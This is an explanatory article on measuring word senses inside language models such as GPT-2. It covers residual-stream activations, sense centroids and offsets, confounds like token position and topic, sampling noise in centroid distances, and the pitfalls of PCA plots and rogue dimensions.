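# Inspecting word senses inside a language model with PCA, sense centroids and the unembedding matrix

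## What word senses, the residual stream and the unembedding matrix are

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and an ambiguous word such as "bank" gets a different vector in each sentence. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these vectors to find out how a model handles ambiguity. They collect the vectors for "bank" from many sentences and average those in which the word has the same meaning. Each average is called a sense centroid. They plot the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They can also apply the unembedding matrix, the part of the model that turns its last vector into scores for words, to the centroids to see whether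 the result is something a person can read.

To follow that procedure, the reader needs to know a little linguistics and a fair amount about the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models.

### Senses, homonyms and polysemes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, define a word sense as "a discrete representation of one aspect of the meaning of a word". They give two dictionary-style definitions (glosses) for "bank": a financial institution that accepts deposits and lends the money out, and sloping land, especially beside a body of water. They add that the word can also mean the building, as in "the bank is on the corner".

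Present-day speakers see no connection between "bank" the financial institution and "bank" the edge of a river. "Bank" is therefore a homonym, which lecture slides from UMass (2017) define as a form shared by unrelated meanings. The institution and its building are related, as they are for "school", "university" and "hospital", so "bank" is also a polyseme, a word form with related meanings. Jurafsky and Martin call any word with several senses polysemous, but mention that others keep the term for related senses. The narrower usage suits a study of distances between vectors better, because one might expect related senses to lie closer together than unrelated ones. Relatedness is partly a matter of judgement, though, since both senses of "bank" go back to Germanic words, the financial one through the Italian word for a moneylender's bench.

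This kind of ambiguity is common in text, even though most dictionary entries have only one sense. According to figures in Penn's *Word sense disambiguation*, 79% of English words have a single sense in WordNet, a large online database of word meanings. But the ambiguous words are the ones people use most, and 84% of the word instances in the British National Corpus have more than one WordNet sense.

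It is less clear how many senses a word has. One test is to join two uses in a single sentence and see whether the result sounds odd. Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?", suggests that the two uses of "serve" are separate senses. Dictionaries tend to list more senses than such tests require, because they are written to help learners. Vectors have no marked boundaries between senses, so the labels "financial" and "river" in any of these studies come from the researcher or a dictionary, and researchers have to measure whether the vectors fall into the same groups.

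### Why one vector per word blends the senses

Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe learn one fixed vector for each word from the company it keeps in a large body of text. "Bank" has a single vector in such a system, and that vector has to serve for every use of the word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the result is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors which the senses would have had as separate words:

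v(bank) ≈ α · v(financial) + β · v(river)

The weights are the shares of the two senses in the text, so if four uses in five are financial, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. Researchers tested this by taking pairs of ordinary words, replacing both words in each pair with one invented word, and training a vector for the invented word. With 1,000 such pairs in GloVe, the trained vectors and the predicted blends had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones). The average fell to 0.77 when invented words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, which is still high for vectors of 300 numbers.

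A transformer also begins with one fixed vector per vocabulary item. Arora and colleagues did not test transformers, so their formula may or may not describe that vector well. But like the vectors they studied, it cannot depend on the sentence, so the layers that follow must produce everything that distinguishes the two senses of "bank".

### From text to activations

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced the GPT-2 family of models in 2019. The smallest, GPT-2 Small, is tiny by present standards but convenient to study. It has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. It is a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right. Current chat models mostly follow the same design at a much larger size.

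The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The river bank" becomes three tokens, "The", " river" and " bank", with each space belonging to the token after it. The model then takes each token's row from its embedding matrix, which has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. GPT-2 adds to this row a vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. RStudio's *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (2023) describes the next stage as twelve blocks, or layers, that have the same structure but separate weights.

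Before the first layer, the vector for "bank" is identical in "The river bank" and "The savings bank", because the token and its position are the same in both.

What the layers do to that vector is easiest to follow in terms of the residual stream, a view that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, and a layer never overwrites it. The layer computes something and adds the result. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes the update in two lines, which in simplified notation are:

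h′ = h + Attention(h at this position and at all earlier positions)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual-stream vector before the layer and h_next is the vector after it. Below, "activation" means the residual-stream vector at one position after one layer. The formulas omit the normalisation that most modern models apply to a copy of h before each of the two steps. This normalisation doesn't change the running vector itself.

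Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, twelve in GPT-2 Small. For the position of "bank", a head computes a matching score between that position's vector and the vector at every position it can access. It turns these scores into weights that sum to one, multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. If a head gives "river" a large weight, it adds a transformed copy of the vector for "river" to the running vector for "bank". In "The savings bank", the same head would add something from "savings" instead, so the two vectors for "bank" differ from the first layer on.

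The attention in a decoder-only model is causal, which means that a position has access to itself and to earlier positions, and never to later ones. The consequences for an ambiguous word are severe. In "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed", nothing before "bank" differs, so the activations at "bank" are identical at all twelve layers, and no amount of analysis will find the sense in them. (Where in the sentence to record an activation is therefore a real decision for anyone who collects them.)

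The MLP (multilayer perceptron), also called a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by another learned matrix to get back to 768 numbers. An MLP cannot move information from the word "river" to another position, but once attention has done so, an MLP can respond to the combination of that information and what was already in the vector.

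After twelve layers, the vector at "bank" is the sum of its starting vector and 24 additions, one from attention and one from an MLP in each layer. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page of course material on interpretability, shows the computation as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. "The river bank" has three tokens, so its grid in GPT-2 Small has 36 activations. Twelve are for "bank", and a researcher can copy any of them while the model runs.

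### From the last activation to a prediction

To make a prediction, the model takes the activation after the last layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U:

logits = W_U · norm(h)

In GPT-2 Small h is a column of 768 numbers, W_U has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, and the outcome is a column of 50,257 numbers called logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their W_U has the two dimensions the other way round. The arithmetic is the same.)

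GPT-2 normalises activations with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each one, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. After the division, every vector has the same length, the square root of 768, or about 27.7. The logits therefore depend on the direction of the activation h but not on its length, so doubling h leaves them unchanged. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean.

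Each row of W_U belongs to one token. The model computes that token's logit as the dot product of its row with the normalised activation, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The logit is high when the activation points in the direction of the row, and higher still if the row is long. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) distinguishes models that "tie" the two matrices, using the embedding matrix again for unembedding, from models that learn a separate one. GPT-2 ties them, so the 768 numbers that represent "bank" in the input are also used to compute its logit.

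Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of token t = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding the same amount to every logit would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

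In this formula, h can also come from an earlier layer. The activation after layer 5, for example, also has 768 numbers, so it fits the same matrix. Applying the final normalisation and W_U to an earlier activation is called the logit lens. The resulting list of tokens may or may not be meaningful.

### What the last activation is for

Training adjusts the weights so that the output at each position gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. At "bank" in "The river bank was muddy", that token is "was". The sense of "bank" affects the last activation only so far as it helps with that prediction, so there is no reason to expect this activation to be the model's fullest account of what "bank" means in the sentence. After many uses of the word, the best guesses will be a full stop, "and" or "of" in either sense. The top of the list of predicted tokens can therefore easily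 contain no hint of water or money, even in a model that handles the two senses well.

Attention in each layer takes as input the previous layer's output at the current token and all the tokens before it. When the model gets to "muddy", it can use activations at "bank" from every layer except the last, whose output goes only to the unembedding matrix. So if there is a record of the sense at "bank" that later words can use, it must be in a layer before the last. This follows from the architecture and does not show that any given model keeps such a record. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of how to read activations as words, describes the same progression, with the first layer holding little more than the identity of the current token, the last layer holding the next-token prediction, and the model's computation in between.

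Encoder models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, differ in both respects. Their attention runs in both directions, so in "The bank was muddy" the vector at "bank" can draw on "muddy" from the first layer on, while GPT-2's vector at "bank" cannot. Their main training task is to predict hidden words from the text on either side, and the output at each position is a prediction of the word at that position. Because of these differences, a finding about the senses of "bank" in one type of model may not hold in the other.

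For a word like "bank", we can ask whether its activations separate by sense, and at which layers that separation can be read as words. Vectors can separate by sense even when the words nearest to them don't reveal the senses, as Arora and colleagues found with the older kind of word vector. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages containing the word "access", computed a vector for the context in each, and sorted these vectors into five clusters. The words nearest to the centre of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they applied a linear transformation fitted to map average contexts onto word vectors, the words nearest to the same centre were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

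## Collecting activations and averaging them by sense

To compare the senses of a word such as "bank" inside a model, researchers collect sentences already labeled by sense and choose a reading position, the token at which they will record the activation. They run each sentence through the model once, copy the activation after each layer, and average the copies for each sense at each layer. With two senses and 100 sentences per sense, GPT-2 Small's 12 layers yield 2,400 activations of 768 numbers each, which is very little data. The hard part is choosing the sentences and the reading position so that the averages differ only because of the sense.

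### Centroids, word means and offsets

Write h_i for the activation in sentence i after some fixed layer. If n_s sentences use the word in sense s, the sense centroid is their average:

μ_s = (1/n_s) · (sum of h_i over the sentences with sense s)

For a word with K senses, the word mean is the average of the centroids, and a sense offset is the step from the word mean to one centroid:

m = (1/K) · (μ_1 + … + μ_K)

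d_s = μ_s − m

The word mean gives each sense equal weight, regardless of how many sentences each sense has. If a collection has 80 financial sentences and 20 river sentences, averaging all 100 activations instead gives 0.8 · μ_financial + 0.2 · μ_river, which is close to the financial centroid. The river offset from that point is four times as long as the financial offset, only because there are fewer river sentences. With equal weights, both offsets are half as long as the difference between the centroids, and they point in opposite directions. A word with two senses therefore has a single direction of difference at each layer.

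Averaging shrinks whatever varies from sentence to sentence and keeps what the sentences of one sense have in common. Subtracting the word mean then removes what both sets share, such as the identity of the token "bank". The resulting offset contains every systematic difference between the two sets of sentences, so it may reflect differences other than sense. Because a centroid is an average, the model may not produce that exact vector in any sentence.

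### What the model has read at "bank"

Many natural sentences are useless for this purpose because causal attention prevents the activation at a word from reflecting anything that comes after it. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, recorded activations at the ambiguous word in three decoder-only models. One of their example sentences is "The bank of the river was muddy", where every clue to the sense comes after "bank".

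They also give "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as a pair with matching positions. The two sentences differ only after "bank", so in a causal model the activations at "bank" are identical and the offset between them is zero at every layer. The stimulus list for their swapping experiment has a better pair, "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". But the list for their layer-by-layer measurements includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", where the distance at "pen" is zero for the same reason. Only a handful of pairs have this fault, and they lower the average distance a little.

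One remedy is to put the disambiguating words first, as in "The river bank was muddy". The researcher can then still record the activation at the word itself, which is probably what most people mean by the activation for a sense. But attention can copy information about "river" into the position of "bank". If every river sentence contains "river bank", the river centroid will contain a good deal of this copied information, and a readout that lists "river" may reflect only that. Varying the cues and their distance from the word ("We dragged the canoe out of the water and up onto the bank") keeps any single cue from dominating the average. For sentences from ordinary text, researchers can show people each sentence only as far as "bank", ask them for the sense, and drop the sentences where they can't tell.

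Another remedy is to use the activation at a later token, when the model has read the whole sentence. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that later positions keep information about earlier words. They trained a classifier to predict a property of one word in a five-word sentence, such as whether the subject is animate, from the last-layer vector at each of the five positions. With a small version of Llama, the classifier had severe difficulty at positions before the word, but its accuracy was fairly stable at positions after it.

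The activation at "muddy" mainly represents "muddy", so comparing it with the activation at "closed" compares two different words. The token where the activation is read has to be the same in every sentence, such as a full stop or a fixed closing phrase. Even then, the activation reflects the whole sentence so far, including "bank". A researcher can replace "bank" with "place" in every sentence and measure again. Any separation that remains comes from the other words.

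Repeating the sentence is one way to keep the reading position on the word. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) proposes a prompt of the form "Rewrite the sentence: x, rewritten sentence: x", where both x's are the same sentence, and uses vectors only from the second copy. The method pools the vectors of the whole second copy, so reading only the second "bank" is an adaptation of it. At that position the model can attend to "for fishing" in the first copy, which makes the previously unusable pair usable.

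When the sentence is repeated, the model is copying and can probably predict the word after the second "bank" with near certainty. The activation there may therefore represent the next word more strongly than the meaning of "bank". "For money" and "for fishing" happen to avoid this problem because the next word is "for" in both. A separation at the second "bank" shows that the model can apply the full sentence to the word when it appears again. It is not evidence about the first "bank", where the activations are still identical.

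The most drastic option is to change the model so that each position can attend to later ones. Feng and colleagues also tested versions of Llama changed in this way, after extra training on filling in masked words. Vectors at early positions then carried information about later words, as in BERT. However, the same training weakened the models' use of earlier context, and accuracy fell as the distance from the earlier word grew. Further contrastive training, which teaches a model to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts different ones, helped the models keep using context in both directions. The retrained models are useful for producing good word vectors, but they are a poor substitute in interpretability work, because an offset found in a retrained Llama may not exist in the original.

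Encoders need none of these remedies. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that this makes encoders and decoders awkward to compare, because a lower separation score in a decoder does not show that it is less sensitive to context unless the researcher has controlled the word's position in the sentence.

### The extraction method changes the apparent layer

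Feng and colleagues collected activations only from the last layer, partly because in theory it should contain the richest information about context. There is now good evidence against relying on that layer, and against trusting a layer profile from any single extraction method.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, studied 58 properties of English words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, most of them taken from human ratings or behaviour. They used five encoders and five decoders, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and extracted a vector for each word at every layer in three ways:

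- isolated: the word alone, with no context
- template: the word in "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- averaged: the mean over 50 random web sentences that contain the word

For each combination of property, model, layer and method, they fitted a linear regression to predict the property from the vectors. They trained and tested it on separate parts of a random sample of 4,000 words, and repeated this with ten samples. Their main score, selectivity, is the share of variance the regression explains (R²) minus the R² it reaches after a random shuffle of the property's values.

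Context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and improved selectivity for all 58 properties. The averaged vectors did somewhat better than the template ones. With context, selectivity also peaked earlier and varied less from layer to layer than with isolated words, staying at 80–90% of its peak through much of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff judge these differences to be about as large as those between models. The last layer was not the best for any property in any model, and in decoders less than 1% of the best layers were in the final fifth of the network.

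These results are more about the method than about senses. Each word had one value per property, and the 50 sentences for "bank" would mix its senses together, so the results don't show where "river" and "financial" separate. Some of the advantage of the averaged vectors may also come from having 50 samples instead of one. Still, if the layer at which a model seems to represent concreteness depends on how one extracts the vector, the same could easily be true for senses. A claim such as "the senses of 'bank' separate at layer 6" should state the reading position and preferably include a similar result from a second position.

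### Where the labelled sentences come from

SemCor, the classic hand-labelled source, is text from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English from 1961, with words marked by WordNet sense. It covers a wide vocabulary, so most words occur only a few times in each sense, and WordNet's distinctions are often finer than a study of "bank" requires. CoarseWSD-20 covers only twenty nouns, including "bank", with a few clearly different senses for each and sentences from Wikipedia. In both collections, common senses have many more examples than rare ones, and the words that help identify the sense may come after the ambiguous word.

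Marques and colleagues use an article's topic in place of sense labels. Their toolkit searches for "bank" in the introductions of Wikipedia articles from the categories "Banking" and "Rivers". This takes little effort and gives a lot of text, but, as they acknowledge, an article can use the word in an unexpected sense. The search also ignores capitalization, so it matches "Bank" in company names, presumably more often under "Banking" than under "Rivers". A case-sensitive model has different tokens for "Bank" and "bank".

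Much recent work uses sentences written by a language model, largely because a researcher can ask for exactly the sentences a comparison needs. Scott and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft theirs and then edited them. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for ten sentences of about 15 words for each of two senses of 100 English homonyms. They told the model not to add endings or capitals to the homonym or otherwise change its form, but they didn't specify where in the sentence the disambiguating words should fall. Linguists then checked most of the English sentences for grammar and plausibility, but Ma and colleagues warn that such sentences may still be biased or unnatural, especially for rare words.

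### What else could separate the centroids

Several things other than the sense could cause the financial and river centroids to be far apart, and most of them are easy to introduce by accident.

*The tokens may differ.* GPT-2 has separate tokens for "bank" with and without a preceding space, and for "Bank" and "banks". If one sense has more plurals, the centroids will differ even before the first layer. Researchers can control for this by requiring the same token in every sentence and checking the vectors before layer 1, which should then differ only by position. Marques and colleagues include this check in their plots. They also locate the word by its character position in the text, because searching the token list for its spelling is unreliable.

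*Longer words may split into several tokens.* Feng et al., Tikhomirova et al. and Ma et al. all average the vectors of the pieces (mean pooling). This is fairly harmless in an encoder. In a decoder, the first piece's vector is computed without the later pieces, and the average mixes it with their vectors. The toolkit from Marques et al. uses only the first piece's vector, which is worse for a split word in a decoder. Using the last piece's vector is safer, and using only single-token words avoids the problem.

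Some studies average activations over the whole sentence instead, which includes the cue words in the average. For "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the sentence averages would differ even though the two vectors for "bank" are identical. Averaging only the ambiguous word's activations controls for this.

*Part of speech may differ.* Of the ten sentences that Ma and colleagues print for "lean" in the sense "to bend", nine have "to", "would" or "would often" directly before the word. None of those for the sense "having little flesh" does. The two centroids will therefore differ as verb and adjective as well as in meaning, and Ma and colleagues found that homonyms separate more when their senses differ in part of speech. Using words with two noun senses, like "bank", removes this difference, provided the sentences don't include the verb, as in "Don't bank on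 getting help from them".

*Position and grammatical role may differ.* Because of GPT-2's position vectors, a word that is usually second in one set and eighth in the other will have different centroids even if nothing else differs. Matching positions across senses solves this. Scott and colleagues also measured how far a word's activation moves when only the word order changes, as with "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.223 for such words and 0.546 for homonyms. So word order alone does not explain the separation of homonyms, although a word's activation can evidently move quite far while its sense stays the same.

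If all the river sentences begin "We walked along the" and all the financial ones begin "She opened an account at the", the centroids will reflect these openings. Every template should therefore appear with both senses ("They photographed the river bank", "They photographed the savings bank"). It also helps to leave some templates out when computing the centroids, then check whether activations from those templates lie nearer to the centroid for the correct sense.

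Topic is the hardest confound to exclude, because sense and topic nearly always go together. Almost any word that follows "deposit" and "money" may have an activation that carries some financial information. The reordered sentences of Scott and colleagues don't test this, because both versions contain the same words. The toolkit from Marques and colleagues can't test it either, because it defines the senses by topic. Marques and colleagues argue that any separation must be due to context. That is right if the tokens and positions match, but the separation could come from the topic of the context rather than the sense of "bank".

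There are two reasonable controls for topic. One is to measure other words in the same sentences. Ma and colleagues drew random words from each pair of sentences, 30 times per pair, and subtracted the similarity of those words from the similarity of the homonyms. If the activations at "the" and "was" separate as clearly as those at "bank", the effect is not specific to "bank". The other is to write sentences in which sense and topic conflict, such as "He had lost all his money at cards and sat down on the muddy bank" or "The flood had reached the doors of the savings bank". If the activation at "bank" groups with river uses in the first sentence and financial uses in the second, topic is a much less likely explanation. The rarity of such sentences in ordinary text is perhaps the best argument for having a model or a person write them.

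### How sampling noise separates centroids

Even when all of this is under control, two centroids will never coincide, because each is computed from a sample of sentences. Each differs by some random error from the true centroid, which is the average over all possible sentences of that kind. These errors add up across the 768 coordinates.

Let Σ1 be the covariance matrix of the activations for sense 1, which describes how they scatter around their true centroid. Its trace, tr(Σ1), is the sum of the variances of the 768 coordinates, or equivalently the average squared distance from an activation to the true centroid. Averaging n1 independent sentences divides this by n1, so the estimated centroid lies at an average squared distance of tr(Σ1)/n1 from the true one. The errors for the two senses are independent and average to zero, so the cross terms vanish when one squares the difference, which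 leaves:

E‖μ̂1 − μ̂2‖² = ‖μ1 − μ2‖² + tr(Σ1)/n1 + tr(Σ2)/n2

Here μ̂1 and μ̂2 are the estimated centroids, μ1 and μ2 are the true ones, and E is the average over repeated samples. Both added terms are positive, so noise increases the squared distance on average.

Take an invented but convenient case in which both traces are 400, so that a typical activation lies about 20 units from its centroid:

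| True distance | Sentences per sense | Expected squared distance | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 + 40 + 40 = 80 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 + 40 + 40 = 105 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 25 + 4 + 4 = 33 | 5.7 |

With ten sentences per sense, two senses that the model does not distinguish look about 9 units apart, and a real difference of 5 hardly changes the result. The real difference is easy to see with a hundred sentences per sense. The noise also changes across layers because the scatter of the activations does, so a rise in measured distance can come partly from greater scatter rather than from the true centroids moving apart.

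A researcher can estimate both traces from the sample and subtract the two noise terms. The corrected value is right on average, though it can be negative when the true distance is small. Shuffling the sense labels many times and recomputing the distance gives a baseline without a formula. Splitting the financial sentences randomly into two halves also works, but 100 sentences leave only 50 in each half, which raises the expected squared distance in the example from 8 to 16. The toolkit by Marques and colleagues reports how many occurrences it found, but it has no significance test or minimum sample size and leaves these checks to the user.

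Adding more sentences does not remove the effects of topic, templates or part of speech, because these make the true centroids of the sentence sets differ. The formula also assumes that the sentences are independent, but ten sentences from one GPT-4o reply are unlikely to be. For example, two of the ten sentences for "lean" in the sense "having little flesh" begin "The lean wolves" and "The lean boxer". At "lean", a decoder has processed only "The lean" in both sentences, so the two activations are identical and the sample has at most nine distinct activations.

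## PCA plots of a word's activations, layer by layer

The distance between two centroids doesn't show how the activations from individual sentences are spread around them. To see that, researchers usually draw a plot in which each point is the activation for "bank" in one sentence. An activation in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers and the plot has only two dimensions, so it leaves out most of the information. PCA keeps the two directions of greatest variance, which may not be the directions in which the senses differ.

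### How PCA produces a plot

Suppose a researcher has 100 financial and 100 river sentences, and takes the activation at "bank" after one layer in each of them, x_1 to x_200. PCA then has four steps:

1. Compute the average activation x̄ and subtract it from every activation, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/200) · sum of (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ, which has 768 rows and 768 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and every other entry measures how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
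3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which C · v = λ · v. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second has the largest variance of all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.
4. Take the dot products (x_i − x̄) · v_1 and (x_i − x̄) · v_2. These are the horizontal and vertical positions of sentence i.

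PCA makes no use of the sense labels. The researcher adds them afterwards by colouring the points.

x̄ weights every sentence equally. If one sense has more sentences than another, x̄ is not the word mean, and the rarer sense looks like a set of outliers in the plot.

The usual measure of how much a plot retains is the cumulative explained variance, which *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines as the sum of the first k eigenvalues divided by the sum of them all:

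CEV(k) = (λ_1 + … + λ_k) / (λ_1 + … + λ_768)

If CEV(2) is 0.3, a two-dimensional plot leaves out 70% of the variance.

### One fit per layer, one for all layers, or one on the centroids

Most researchers fit PCA separately at each layer. *Representations in Motion* (2026), for example, has a plot for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because each layer has its own fit, positions in one plot have no fixed relation to those in the next. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and the software returns either one more or less arbitrarily. The river sentences can therefore jump from the left at layer 5 to the right at layer 6 without any corresponding change in the model.

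Flipping the axes so that the financial centroid is always on the right corrects for the arbitrary sign of PCA components, but the axes still differ between layers. The first component at layer 5 and the first component at layer 6 are different directions in the 768-dimensional space. If the top two components swap order between layers, a horizontal separation becomes vertical. The scale can also change. Readers can compare whether the senses separate in each plot and how much variance each axis explains, but not a cluster's position or the direction it seems to move between layers.

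To make positions comparable across layers, a researcher can pool the 2,400 activations from all 12 layers and fit PCA once. But the average activation changes from layer to layer, often by a lot, so the first components may mostly separate layer 2 from layer 10. Subtracting each layer's average before fitting removes that shift, but it doesn't help if the model represents the sense along one direction at layer 3 and another at layer 9. The shared axes can then make the separation between senses appear to fade when only its direction has changed.

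*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) proposes FlowLens, a different kind of shared fit that joins the activations from all layers into one long vector per prompt. For GPT-2 Small, that would be 12 · 768 = 9,216 numbers. Each prompt becomes one point in a single plot, so readers can compare prompts but can't see at which layer two senses separate.

The remaining option is to fit PCA on averaged activations. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) does this for a model that plays a game in rounds, because PCA on the single activations would mix in variance from individual games and obscure the structure of interest. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) averages 30 runs for each point, which still leaves 1,001 points per layer to fit.

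Fitting PCA to the two centroids of a word with two senses always gives one axis, the line through both centroids, which explains 100% of the variance between them. In general, K centroids give at most K − 1 axes. The centroids of two random halves of the financial sentences would also give one axis that explains 100%. Projecting individual activations onto the axis is still useful, because the axis is the sense offset at that layer. But the axis now depends on the sense labels, which matters for the errors described below.

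### How a plot can hide a sense

Imagine that the senses differ along one axis, with the financial activations centred on +2 and the river activations on −2. Within each sense the variance along this axis is 1. If the two senses have equally many sentences, the total variance on the axis is the variance within the senses plus the variance of the two means:

1 + 2² = 5

Now suppose that the activations also vary along a second, perpendicular axis unrelated to sense, such as the position of "bank" in the sentence, and that the variance there is 9. PCA makes this axis the first component, with 9/14 or 64% of the variance, so the two senses overlap completely along the plot's horizontal axis. Yet if the activations follow bell curves, a cut at zero on the sense axis assigns 97.7% of the sentences to the correct sense.

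Here the sense is still visible on the vertical axis. If there were three nuisance axes with variances 9, 8 and 7, the sense would be the fourth component and wouldn't appear in the plot, though the cut would work just as well.

PCA is most likely to miss the difference between two senses when one of them is rare. If p is the share of sentences with one sense and g is the gap between the means, the two senses add p · (1 − p) · g² to the variance. With a gap of 4, that is 4 for an even split but only 1.44 when one sentence in ten is about a river, so the total variance on the sense axis falls from 5 to 2.44.

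Something similar happens in real models. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) plots moments when a speech model is mainly producing speech or mainly taking it in. The two groups separate along the first component in the lower layers and along the second in deeper ones. Someone who looked only at the first component might conclude that the deeper layers lose the distinction.

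The obvious remedy is to look at more components. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) fits up to ten and correlates each with the length of time under study. For two senses, the equivalent measure is the gap between the centroids on each component, divided by the spread within a sense. The explained variance shows how much a plot omits, but it is a poor guide to which component matters, since the 64% in the example has nothing to do with sense.

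### How senses can seem to separate when they don't

The opposite error comes from having few sentences and many dimensions. If 20 activations don't fit into fewer than 19 dimensions, and each is labelled "financial" or "river" by a coin toss, a flat boundary (the equivalent of a line on a page) can always separate the two groups, even though the labels are random.

A set of 768 weights w and an offset b separates the two senses perfectly if w · x_i + b equals +1 for every financial activation and −1 for every river one. This gives 20 equations with 769 unknowns, which always have a solution for points in general position. The same is true for all 1,048,576 ways of labelling the 20 points, so a researcher who chooses the direction after seeing the labels can always produce a plot with perfect separation.

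The line through two centroids is a direction of this kind. In the earlier example of sampling noise, two senses that the model did not distinguish had centroids about 9 units apart, with ten sentences per sense. If the scatter is the same in all 768 coordinates, single activations spread by about 0.7 units along any one line (the square root of 400/768). Noise alone would then produce a plot with two tight groups 9 units apart. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effect is usually weaker, but it can still be large.

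Ordinary PCA is much safer here because it doesn't use the labels. There are 184,756 ways to label 10 of 20 sentences "financial", and only two of them put the senses at opposite ends of a given component, so random labels would be extremely unlikely to split cleanly on the first component. With three sentences per sense, however, the chance is 2 in 20 for each component, and someone who inspects several components at 12 layers has many chances to find a clean split by luck. Even a split that isn't due to luck may reflect one of the confounds described earlier rather than the sense.

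Two checks deal with most of this. The first is to compute x̄ and the axes from some of the sentences and then plot the others, preferably ones with different templates. In the noise example, the new sentences would all form one cluster between the two groups. The second is to shuffle the labels many times and measure the separation after each shuffle. PCA axes can stay the same, but the researcher must recompute a centroid axis after each shuffle, or the comparison will be too favourable.

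Researchers increasingly treat PCA plots as illustrations only. *Representations in Motion* computes all its measurements in the full space. *Temporal Preference Concepts* calls its plots descriptive rather than inferential. It warns that projecting from 2,560 dimensions to two can distort, even though the first two components explain 74% of the variance at one of the positions it lists.

### When a few numbers dominate the plot

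PCA looks for the directions of greatest variance, so a single coordinate with very large values can dominate the first component. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found such coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and called them rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

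To measure how much a few coordinates affect similarity, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens, removed the most influential coordinates, and computed it again. After they removed one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 23% after they removed three. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, which is closer to what PCA uses.

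The rogue dimensions responded strongly to the first position in the text and to the full stop, so a plot that they dominate may show mainly which sentences begin with the word. Setting these dimensions to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

A large coordinate that is nearly constant does no harm, because PCA subtracts the average. The problem is a coordinate that is large and also varies. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the average was enough to improve most models, but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance. Standardisation worked best overall. It also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

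z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardizing the activations gives every coordinate an average of 0 and a variance of 1. After this step, cosine similarities agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity at every layer except the early layers of BERT. Late layers did about as well as middle ones, although earlier work had suggested that late layers represent word meaning poorly.

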